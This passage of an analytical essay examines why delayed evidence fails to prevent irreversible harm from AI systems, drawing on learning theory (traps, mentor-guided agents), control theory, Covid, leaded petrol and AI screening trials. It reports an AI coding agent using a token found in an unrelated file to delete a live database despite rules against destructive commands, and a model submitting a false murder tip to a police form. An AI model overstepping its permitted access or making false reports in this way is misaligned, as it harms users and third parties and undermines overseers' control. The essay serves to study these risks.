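Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees rely on trying every option and keeping what works. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) gives an example where this fails. In the first round, an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to "heaven", where it receives a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to "hell", where it receives 0. The agent can never leave either place, and it has no way of knowing beforehand which action leads where.

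Whichever action the agent is designed to choose is wrong in one of the two possible worlds, and there the agent loses all 1,000 units of reward over 1,000 rounds. Choosing by coin toss reduces the expected loss to 500 in both worlds, but the expected loss per round stays at one half however long the agent continues. Ordinary regret guarantees require the average loss per round to approach zero.

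In this example, the agent gets accurate feedback on its choice immediately, so the feedback delay (D) is zero. But H is also zero, so the agent can't use that feedback. Only information that arrived before the choice could help.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes how learning theorists usually avoid this "Heaven or Hell" problem. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others reset it to the starting point at regular intervals, which is realistic in simulated surgery but not with a living patient. Others judge the agent only by how well it acts from whatever state it has reached.

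Judging an agent only against the best it can still do from its present state can hide a fatal error. An agent in "hell" receives 0 reward whatever it does, so every choice it makes there counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter make a related point in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015): an agent can achieve one standard kind of long-run optimality by entering traps, which it cannot leave and where the rewards may be very low but the best policy is simple. A company could make the same mistake with late evidence if it compared an AI manager's decisions each quarter with the best ones still available. A manager that bankrupted the company in the first quarter could then score perfectly in every later quarter.

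Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in any environment that follows computable probabilities. Such an agent can never stop exploring completely, because an option it has neglected might turn out to be better. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event will eventually either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can do very little is the kind that cannot destroy itself.

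The proof assumes that the agent cannot obtain nearly maximal rewards forever, since it could then stop exploring with little loss. The theorem also does not specify when the disaster would occur, and it applies to idealized agents with a guarantee that no deployed AI system has. But Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, observes a similar problem in more ordinary algorithms that repeat a task in episodes and explore at random. If they are designed to learn in sufficiently general environments, they eventually enter every trap they encounter. In both cases, the exploration needed for the guarantee also makes the agent unsafe.

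### From a sum to a product

Standard learning theory adds up rewards, so good rounds can make up for bad ones. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace the sum with a product. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a car crash. The payoff μ[t] is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T rounds is then

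μ[1] × μ[2] × … × μ[T]

Suppose the payoff in each of 1,000 rounds is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and that it is always 0.999. The payoffs add up to 999 out of a possible 1,000, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in every round is their product, 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 63%. For a 99% chance of avoiding one over all 1,000 rounds, the risk per round would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

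The sum can also be the same for very different situations. An agent that is perfectly safe in 999 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in the remaining one also has a sum of 999, but its product is zero.

Delayed results make this worse when a system keeps making decisions in the meantime. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and the system makes 10,000 decisions before its first result arrives, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Christiano's low-stakes bound, ρk√T, doesn't help here, because a single decision can be catastrophic.

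This calculation assumes that the risk remains 1 in 10,000 after every safe decision. The risk might instead come from a single hidden flaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system has a flaw that causes a catastrophe in one decision out of 100, and that without the flaw it is perfectly safe. The risk of the first decision is again 1 in 10,000, but the total risk over 10,000 decisions is only about 1%, because a catastrophe is almost certain if the system has the flaw and impossible if it doesn't. The product formula still works, since each safe decision makes the flaw less likely and brings the next payoff closer to 1. An operator who knows only the risk of the first decision cannot tell whether the total risk is 63% or 1%.

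The product is the right measure when the first catastrophe ends everything that matters. It is less suitable for separate deaths, because it does not distinguish between one death and ten. If each of 1,000 rounds carries a 0.001 risk of a death, the expected number of deaths is one, while the product implies a 63% chance of at least one. Plaut and colleagues also analyse the sum, which they interpret as the total irreversible damage, and obtain similar guarantees for both.

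### Asking for help before acting

In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the agent learns from a mentor, whom it can ask for the right action before it acts. It never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The guarantee is that the agent should avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor does while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds. Since the agent never sees the payoffs, this guarantee does not depend on later results.

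In general, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks goes to zero, then in the worst case the chance of catastrophe approaches 100%. This is true even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows in advance which situations it will face.

The proof divides situations into many sections, each with one safe action and one that is slightly risky. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in another. For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds. The answers cover at most a tenth of the sections, and in the rest the agent guesses wrongly about half the time. In one version of the construction, no wrong action carries a risk above 1 in 20,000, but the agent's chance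 of getting through all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result in the same paper needs two further assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must be learnable, meaning that it belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn from examples. (Technically, this requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and situations that are not too concentrated.) Second, similar situations must call for similar actions. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one, using the mentor's action from x′ may add at most L × (distance between x and x′) to the risk, where L is a constant.

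The agent uses the mentor's earlier answers to guess what the mentor would do now. If the mentor chose the guessed action before in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it, and otherwise it asks. Learnability limits how many wrong guesses the agent makes, and similarity limits how much risk each one adds. As the planned number of rounds grows, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks and its total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, go to zero. The total falls even over more rounds because an agent planning for a longer run requires closer similarity from the start.

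The result depends heavily on the assumption about similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of distance that put the two spots far apart. The agent must measure the distance to earlier situations perfectly, though it does not need to know L. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem. Code is especially difficult because changing one character can turn a harmless program into a destructive one.

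### The price of unfamiliar situations

The 2024 result covers only the avoidance of catastrophe, which an agent could sometimes achieve by doing nothing useful. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended it to agents that must also earn high rewards, in worlds where their actions affect what they face later and nobody can reset them. Again the agent eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor and rarely needs to ask. But the bounds on its regret and on its number of questions both grow in proportion to

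T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Dividing by T gives the share of rounds in which the agent asks. The table shows how many decisions it takes before the bound on that share falls to one in ten.

| Dimensions (n) | Growth of the bound | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10,000 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 1 million |
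| 5 | T^(11/12) | 1 trillion |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10^22 |

An agent that made a billion decisions a second would need over 300,000 years to make 10^22. A patient's medical history could easily have more than ten relevant dimensions. These figures are upper bounds, so a real agent might become independent much sooner. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with existing data could improve the bounds considerably. An earlier result for worlds where every mistake is recoverable has the same exponent, so the difficulty comes mainly from covering a large space of unfamiliar situations and would remain if no mistake were final.

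The mentor's help must come before the agent acts. In ordinary online learning, the agent acts and then learns the correct answer, but in both papers by Plaut and coauthors, the mentor answers first. If the answers arrived one step later, the agent would have to guess in every unfamiliar situation, as it does in the Heaven or Hell problem. Anyone who relies on late evidence is in the same position. In the kidney example, the follow-up study may produce the same answer an ideal mentor would give, but too late for the first patients.

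### When no mentor can judge the work

These results can be useful even for work that no person can evaluate, because the mentor in the theorems only has to choose an action and never has to evaluate the AI's work. An engineer who can't tell whether a million lines of new code are safe may still know that it is safe to keep the old program running. For the narrow purpose of avoiding catastrophe, knowing one safe action in each situation is enough.

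Kosoy shows that an agent can sometimes do better than such a mentor. In this model, the adviser must never enter a trap and must choose the best action with at least some small probability ε. The adviser doesn't have to know which action is best, so if every action is safe, an adviser that chooses at random is good enough. The agent hands decisions to the adviser when it isn't sure an action is safe, learns from what the adviser does, and gradually takes over. The number of decisions it hands over grows only with the fourth root of its planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires about ten times as many.

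But the bound also contains the term 1/ε. An adviser who picks among five safe treatments will choose the best one fairly often. An engineer would almost never produce the best million-line program by chance, so ε is almost zero and the guarantee is worthless. In a complex task, therefore, a mentor who knows only a safe fallback can keep the agent safe but can't help it do the work people wanted a superhuman system for. Kosoy's proof is also limited to a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses.

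If the mentor does not know a safe action either, asking for help does not prevent the mistake. In the kidney example, no doctor can yet say whether the new drug is safe. An AI system that asks a doctor before each prescription will harm as many patients as that doctor would have harmed alone. The theorems guarantee the agent's safety only relative to the mentor's, so if the mentor would avoid catastrophe only 60% of the time, the guarantee for the agent is also roughly 60%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor is almost always safe.

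*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor. In each round the agent either abstains, which always yields 0, or follows an existing policy, which yields at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its payoff can change only at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. The agent acts in situations close to the familiar ones, where any loss is limited. It stops acting in a group of similar situations once results show that the policy does harm there, and it always abstains when a situation is too unfamiliar. If all situations come from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per round goes to zero.

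Unlike the agents with mentors, this one learns from its own results, so late evidence could help it. But Liaw and Plaut assume each result arrives before the next decision. With a delay, more losses would accumulate before the agent stopped. Their agent also has to know in advance how quickly the possible harm grows as situations become less familiar, which is hard to know for a new kind of work.

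Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will go to zero, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether the policy works. It can either abstain every time and give up all the possible benefits, or risk an enormous loss. Genuinely new work is likely to present this choice. No error in the model is strictly final, however, since enough later rounds can make up for any finite loss. The model therefore describes a firm that might lose a lot of money better than a patient who might die.

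All of this depends on having a harmless way to abstain. An engineer can usually abstain by leaving an old program running, but a surgeon cannot safely stop halfway through an operation. A patient with a chronic disease may also suffer permanent damage while doctors wait to learn whether a new drug is safe. If both treatment and delay could cause irreversible harm, declining to act is also risky, and the guarantee no longer applies.

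## Harm that strikes fast or grows while the result is awaited

Evidence can also come too late to help with harm that people could have stopped or repaired. Fast harm is complete before anyone can respond, as when an AI agent pays a fraudster who withdraws the money within the hour. Compounding harm starts small and is easy to stop early, but while people wait for a result, it can grow beyond their means to stop it.

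The timing condition from the kidney example applies in both cases. Feedback delay plus response time (D + R) must be less than the time to lasting harm (H). For the kidney drug, H was six months. For fast harm, it may be seconds, so a check that reports within a day would be useless, even though that is excellent by medical standards. For compounding harm, it may be weeks, depending on how quickly the harm grows and how much of it people can handle.

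Closer monitoring shortens D but not R. Someone who watches everything an agent does may still need half a minute to read a command, see that it is wrong and stop it. If H is shorter than that, the protection has to be in place before the agent acts.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command to Railway, which hosted the data. Crane had created the token to manage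 web domains and did not know that it could also delete databases. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, too late to stop the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane restored a three-month-old backup. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent that Saturday helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

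Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the customer has all its data back. The agent's command had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate offsite backups in case of hardware failures and natural disasters.

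The time to lasting harm for the database was therefore at least three days, although the deletion took seconds. Nobody at PocketOS could have counted on having those three days. Eleven days earlier, another customer who had deleted the wrong volume asked for help on Railway's forum (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026), and a Railway employee replied that the deletion command was immediate and permanent. A cautious operator would have believed the employee and treated H as zero.

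The same action also caused a second harm, with a much earlier deadline. Rental firms needed their bookings on Saturday morning, and the data came back too late. Money might compensate them for the extra work, but recovering the data could not undo it. An operator who applies the timing condition to an AI agent's action has to apply it to each effect separately.

Before the incident, Railway held deletions for 48 hours if customers made them through its website, but not if a program sent the command directly. It now holds both kinds of deletion. The change increases H but doesn't help anyone notice mistakes sooner, so it helps only with errors spotted within two days. Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could have restricted the token's powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make it obvious which one to choose.

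### A false tip to the police

Late detection did much less damage in a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and falsely claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

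The feedback delay was thus 72 days, and the police heard nine days later. If detectives had received the tip, they could have wasted time on it within days, so D + R was probably much longer than H. The harm stayed small because the police site had marked the tip as spam and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Officials did not explain why. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable, and the small loss is a poor defense of it, since the late discovery did nothing to limit the harm.

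The discovery could still protect others. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other incidents, all of which the company considers to have had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

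### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

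AI's role in the strike has not been established. Bloomberg reported that Maven, a military intelligence platform made by Palantir, had recommended the site as a target. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), relays American press reports that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, had reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders cannot check these accounts against its findings.

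No later result could have helped the people who died, whatever part AI played. Some Pentagon officials reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. That feedback delay was very short, but H was already over. The evidence that could have saved the children was reportedly much older. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and American analysts noticed the change of use in 2019. They recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. If these reports are right, getting existing evidence to the people choosing targets would have been the most useful improvement.

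Later evidence may still protect people elsewhere. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI will help only if it catches errors that the staff would have missed.

### How harm grows during a delay

Compounding harm leaves time to respond, but the time is easy to overestimate. Suppose an AI agent mistakenly releases a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and the number of infected machines doubles every three days. After three days there are twice as many, after six days four times as many, and after *n* doublings 2ⁿ times as many. The number of doublings is the delay divided by the doubling time, so

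growth factor = 2^(delay / doubling time)

If a harmful program doubles the number of machines it affects every three days, a 21-day delay allows seven doublings, and the harm grows by a factor of 2⁷ = 128. Halving the delay to 10.5 days would reduce that factor to about 11. If the program instead added the original number of machines every three days, the total after 21 days would be only eight times the original.

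The formula also gives the time to lasting harm. If people can deal with the harm only up to a certain size, then

H = doubling time × log₂(largest manageable size / initial size)

Suppose the program starts on 10 computers and the company's security team can clean up at most 1,000. H is then 3 × log₂(100), or about 19.9 days. If the team learns of the problem and responds on day 21, it will be about a day too late, with 1,280 machines infected. A team twice as large would gain only three more days, which would be just enough here. If the program doubled every day and a half, the original team would have about ten days.

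Growth eventually slows as the program runs out of computers to infect, and the exponential formula then overstates the harm. But if people wait for growth to slow by itself before responding, most of the damage may already be done.

### One week in March 2020

Early in the Covid-19 epidemic, infections multiplied quickly while evidence about them was delayed. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average when spread was unrestrained. The effects of physical distancing typically took at least nine days to show, and cases could grow eightfold in that time. Deaths were even later evidence, usually coming about three weeks after infection. If one infection in a hundred was fatal, a single death suggested that about 100 people had caught the virus on the same day as the person who died.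 After three weeks of unrestrained growth, about 12,800 people would be catching it on the day of the death.

Much of the early literature put the doubling time at five to seven days. If cases double every six days, they multiply by 11 during a 21-day delay, compared with 128 if they double every three days. Officials who relied on the slower estimate would have thought they had much more time than they did.

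The British government ordered a national lockdown on 23 March 2020. In its November 2025 report on political decision-making, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England up to 1 July, a reduction of 48%.

That figure comes from a model, because nobody can observe the epidemic that would have followed an earlier lockdown. It agrees with an analysis by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), *Key Epidemiological Drivers and Impact of Interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 Epidemic in England*. They fitted a transmission model to data from hospitals, care homes and the community, and estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400). The calculation assumes that people would have reduced their contacts about as sharply a week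 sooner, when the danger was less visible. If fewer people had complied, the earlier lockdown would have saved fewer lives.

The simple growth formula predicts a larger benefit than a 48% reduction in deaths. With a three-day doubling time, a week's delay multiplies infections by 2^(7/3), or about five, so acting a week earlier would prevent about 80% of the deaths. A 48% reduction implies that the delay roughly doubled them. One likely reason for the difference is that the government had already advised people on 16 March to avoid unnecessary contact, which slowed the epidemic before the lockdown. The unrestrained doubling time therefore doesn't reliably predict the harm from delay once people have begun to respond.

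The estimate of 23,000 deaths covers only the first wave and leaves out the other effects of a lockdown. An earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity in the autumn, so some of the deaths might have been postponed rather than prevented. The Inquiry nevertheless concluded that if the government had introduced milder restrictions sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. This is to be expected when harm compounds, because weaker measures can be enough while it is small.

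### Steering with old measurements

Delay causes a further problem when people have to correct a growing process continuously. Someone balancing a broomstick on one hand while watching it only on a delayed video is responding to where the stick was a moment ago, and a small tilt grows quickly. The stick falls if they move their hand too little, but if they move it enough to stop the fall, they may keep pushing after the stick is upright and tip it over the other way.

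Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, makes this precise. Let *x* be the deviation from the desired state, *a* its growth rate, *τ* the age of the measurement and *k* the strength of the correction. Then

rate of change of x(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Some choice of *k* will make the deviation die away if and only if *aτ* is less than 1. Because *a* equals 0.693 divided by the doubling time, the measurement must be less than about 1.44 doubling times old. For a process that doubles every three days, the limit is 4.3 days.

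Even within this limit, the correction must have the right strength. When *aτ* is 0.5, *k* can be anywhere between 1 and about 2.5 times the growth rate. When *aτ* is 0.9, the upper end falls to about 1.17 times, and at 1 no workable value remains. Engineers also want some margin for error. In *Limitations on Control System Performance* (2000), the control theorist Karl Johan Åström derives a limit of about 0.33 for *aτ* under a common safety margin. For the three-day process, measurements could then be at most 1.4 days old.

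The limit of 1 applies to corrections that are proportional to the old measurement. A controller with a good model can exceed that limit by predicting the current deviation. It takes the old measurement, calculates how much the deviation has grown since, and allows for the corrections it has already made. With a perfect model, it could stabilize the process however old the measurement was.

But a prediction also magnifies errors. With a delay of 21 days and a doubling time of three, the controller multiplies any measurement error by 128. The prediction also depends on an accurate doubling time. If the true figure is 3.5 days, an uncorrected deviation will have grown only 64-fold, and the prediction will be twice as large as it should be. A standard result in control theory is that no linear controller can be guaranteed to tolerate every modelling error of relative size greater than 1/e^(aτ),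 where a is the growth rate and τ is the delay. In this example the limit is 1/128, or about 0.8%, and few models of people or economies are that accurate.

In *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture published in 2003, the engineer Gunter Stein argued that unstable systems are fundamentally harder to control than stable ones and run out of control without a controller. Real controllers also have limited power, so they can stabilize such a system only while its deviation remains fairly small. A rudder can turn only so far, and a security team can clean only so many computers. Once the deviation exceeds what the controller can correct, the controller cannot bring the system back even with perfect information.

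Despite the limit on *aτ*, people can stop an epidemic with three-week-old data, because a lockdown can change the growth rate itself. If it makes the rate negative, infections fall whatever their current number, although they will first have grown throughout the delay. An AI system that people can switch off is similar, provided that switching it off also stops the harm. A system that has to keep running while people correct it is more like the broomstick, so the limit applies fully.

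### Leaded petrol

Harm that is slow and does not compound can also occur before the evidence arrives. In February 1923, a filling station in Dayton, Ohio, sold the first petrol containing tetraethyl lead, an additive that prevented engine knock. People already knew that lead was poisonous, and several workers who made the additive died in 1924. But nobody knew how much harm small amounts of lead in exhaust fumes would do to the public over many years.

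In 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol and appointed a committee of experts. Sales stopped while the committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. After about seven months, it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that longer experience or much wider use might reveal dangers that its study could not, and it urged the government to continue the research. The government did not do so, and for about four decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research. The physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

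In 1979, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues published strong evidence that lead caused subtle harm to children. They compared pupils with high and low levels of lead in their baby teeth, and found that those with more lead scored lower on intelligence tests and behaved worse in class. The United States had begun to reduce lead in petrol a few years earlier, partly because lead ruined catalytic converters, but did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

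For an individual child, H was at most a few years, because lead does much of its damage while the brain is developing. Treatment after exposure does not appear to reverse the damage. Rogan and colleagues (2001) gave children with raised lead levels a drug that removes lead from the blood. The drug lowered those levels but did not improve the children's test scores. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead in early childhood. The phase-out protected children born later, but a child born in Dayton the year leaded petrol went on sale was about 56 when Needleman's study appeared.

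## Deployment that runs ahead of its results

Evidence can come too late to help even when each harm is small and repairable, if an AI system makes enough decisions in the meantime. Suppose a tax office uses an AI system to assess 100,000 returns a day, and the records that show whether an assessment was right arrive 90 days later. A wrong assessment costs a taxpayer money that the office can refund.

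### Counting the unresolved cases

Unresolved cases are decisions that people have already acted on but whose results have not yet arrived. At a steady rate of use, once the first results are in, their number is

unresolved cases = decisions per day × feedback delay in days

For the tax office, this is 100,000 assessments a day × 90 days = 9 million. By day 100, the system has made 10 million assessments. The office has results for the 1 million from the first ten days and is still waiting for the other 9 million.

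Suppose 1% of the assessments are wrong, and the office switches the system off on day 90, when the first results reveal the problem. By then it has made about 90,000 errors, and staff who can correct 300 a day will need 300 days to fix them. The first taxpayers get their refunds three months after the assessment and the last after ten, and more than half wait longer than six months. Some people who can manage without the money for six months will lose their homes if they wait longer.

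In the timing condition, D + R < H, the number of errors has lengthened the response time (R). The office could refund one taxpayer in time, but not thousands. It could hire more staff, but it doesn't know that it needs them until day 90.

### What a perfect record allows

Suppose the first million results show no errors. Under the statistical "rule of three", if *n* independent cases contain no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

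The rule of three estimates the highest failure rate at which a perfect record would still have a 5% chance. If each case fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 2.996/*n*, which people round to 3/*n*.

For the tax office, the limit is 3 failures per million. At that rate, the 9 million unresolved cases would contain about 27 failures. Another calculation gives nearly the same answer. If 27 failures were scattered at random among all 10 million cases, the chance that none fell among the 1 million resolved cases would be 0.9²⁷, or about 6%.

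Twenty-seven wrong tax bills hardly matter. But if the system were checking prescriptions for fatal drug combinations, it could have a perfect record on a million patients and there could still be 27 deaths among those who had already received their medicine.

If no resolved case has failed, the unresolved cases could still include up to about 3 × unresolved / resolved failures. With the 90-day delay assumed in the table and a steady rate of use, this number falls to one on day 360, when the office has 27 million results and is waiting for 9 million. If use keeps growing at a constant percentage rate, the number never falls, because unresolved cases grow as fast as resolved ones.

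| Use doubles every | Share of all cases unresolved | Failures a perfect record allows among them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 87.5% | 21 |
| 45 days | 75% | 9 |
| 90 days | 50% | 3 |
| 360 days | 16% | 0.6 |

### Copies of one model fail together

These figures assume that the cases are independent and that the resolved ones resemble the rest. Both assumptions are doubtful when copies of one AI model handle the cases. A thousand human tax assessors will misunderstand the rules in many different ways, but copies of a model share the same learned parameters, so a payslip layout that confuses one will probably confuse them all.

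Suppose the returns come in batches of 1,000, each from the employees of one company, and the system gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong. The million resolved cases then amount to 1,000 independent trials, so by the rule of three, the failure rate could be as high as 3 per 1,000 batches. At that rate, 27 of the 9,000 unresolved batches could fail, producing 27,000 wrong assessments.

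The overlap is usually partial. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of cases, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a batch and ρ is the correlation between cases in it. With batches of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.01, a million cases provide about as much information as 91,000 independent ones, so the number of failures allowed among the unresolved cases rises from 27 to about 300.

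A change that affects everyone at once is worse. If the government changes the tax rules on day 50, the first results under the new rules arrive on day 140, after the system has made another 9 million assessments. Results from before the change put no upper limit on the errors that only the new rules can cause. The system may also show no signs of trouble in the meantime. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model's performance can decline while standard measurements such as processor and memory use remain normal.

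Using several companies' models helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Overlap was greater between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The number of providers may therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated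 Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns.

Forecasts provide weaker evidence of the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. But the models' errors on each question are measured against the same outcome, so some correlation is inevitable. If three ideal forecasters gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors would be perfectly correlated.

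Shared judgments can also turn a minor harm into a serious one. Being turned down for one job is usually a small loss, because the applicant can try elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank CVs and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews, but around 20% received none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so error explains only part of the difference. But an applicant whom the models all underrate for the same reason is rejected everywhere, and each firm sees only its own ordinary rejection.

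### When the result describes an older version

By the time a result arrives, the maker may also have replaced the version that was tested. This happened with a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, whose main result appeared in The Lancet in January 2026.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software highlighted suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read the mammogram. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after screening has found nothing, either between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. For the last women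 to join, the two years ended in December 2024, and the paper was published 13 months later.

The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), but the trial did show, by its own criterion, that the AI-supported method was not substantially worse. Each group had about 53,000 women, so these rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. Even a trial of this size recorded fewer than 200 interval cancers, so a much smaller one would have revealed very little.

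The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared version 2.1 on 25 November 2024, about two weeks before the last women in the trial completed their two years. Hospitals could use version 2.1 from December, so it had been available for over a year when the result for version 1.7 came out. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), which records a further clearance that August, still lists version 2.1.

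The software had also spread far beyond the trial. *ScreenPoint Medical showcases Transpara Breast AI suite at RSNA 2025* (AI Spectrum India, 2025), which repeats the company's own figures, reports that Transpara had processed more than 11 million mammograms and was in use in over 30 countries.

The trial still provides some evidence about version 2.1, because the two versions perform similarly on old mammograms. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations with known outcomes. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the earlier version. Of the 200 interval cancers, version 2.1 gave the highest score to 89 and the earlier version to 90.

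Many individual scores changed even though the total stayed stable. Of the 90 interval cancers that received the top score from version 1.7, 24 lost it in version 2.1, while 23 others gained it. In the Swedish trial, two radiologists read each mammogram with the top score, and one read each of the rest. Under that procedure, the women with the 24 cancers that lost the top score would have had one radiologist read their images instead of two. A hospital can quickly check a new version's scores on stored images, but it can't learn from those images how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

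General-purpose AI models change much faster. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, the company would release about six more models while a user waited 90 days for results. A user who switched to each new model would only get results for models they no longer used. However, not every release replaces the one before it, and some users can keep an old version.

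A predecessor's failures are useful evidence about a new model because the two may share errors, and the more they have in common, the stronger that evidence is. The predecessor's successes are weaker evidence, because an update can introduce new faults.

### Is adoption slow enough?

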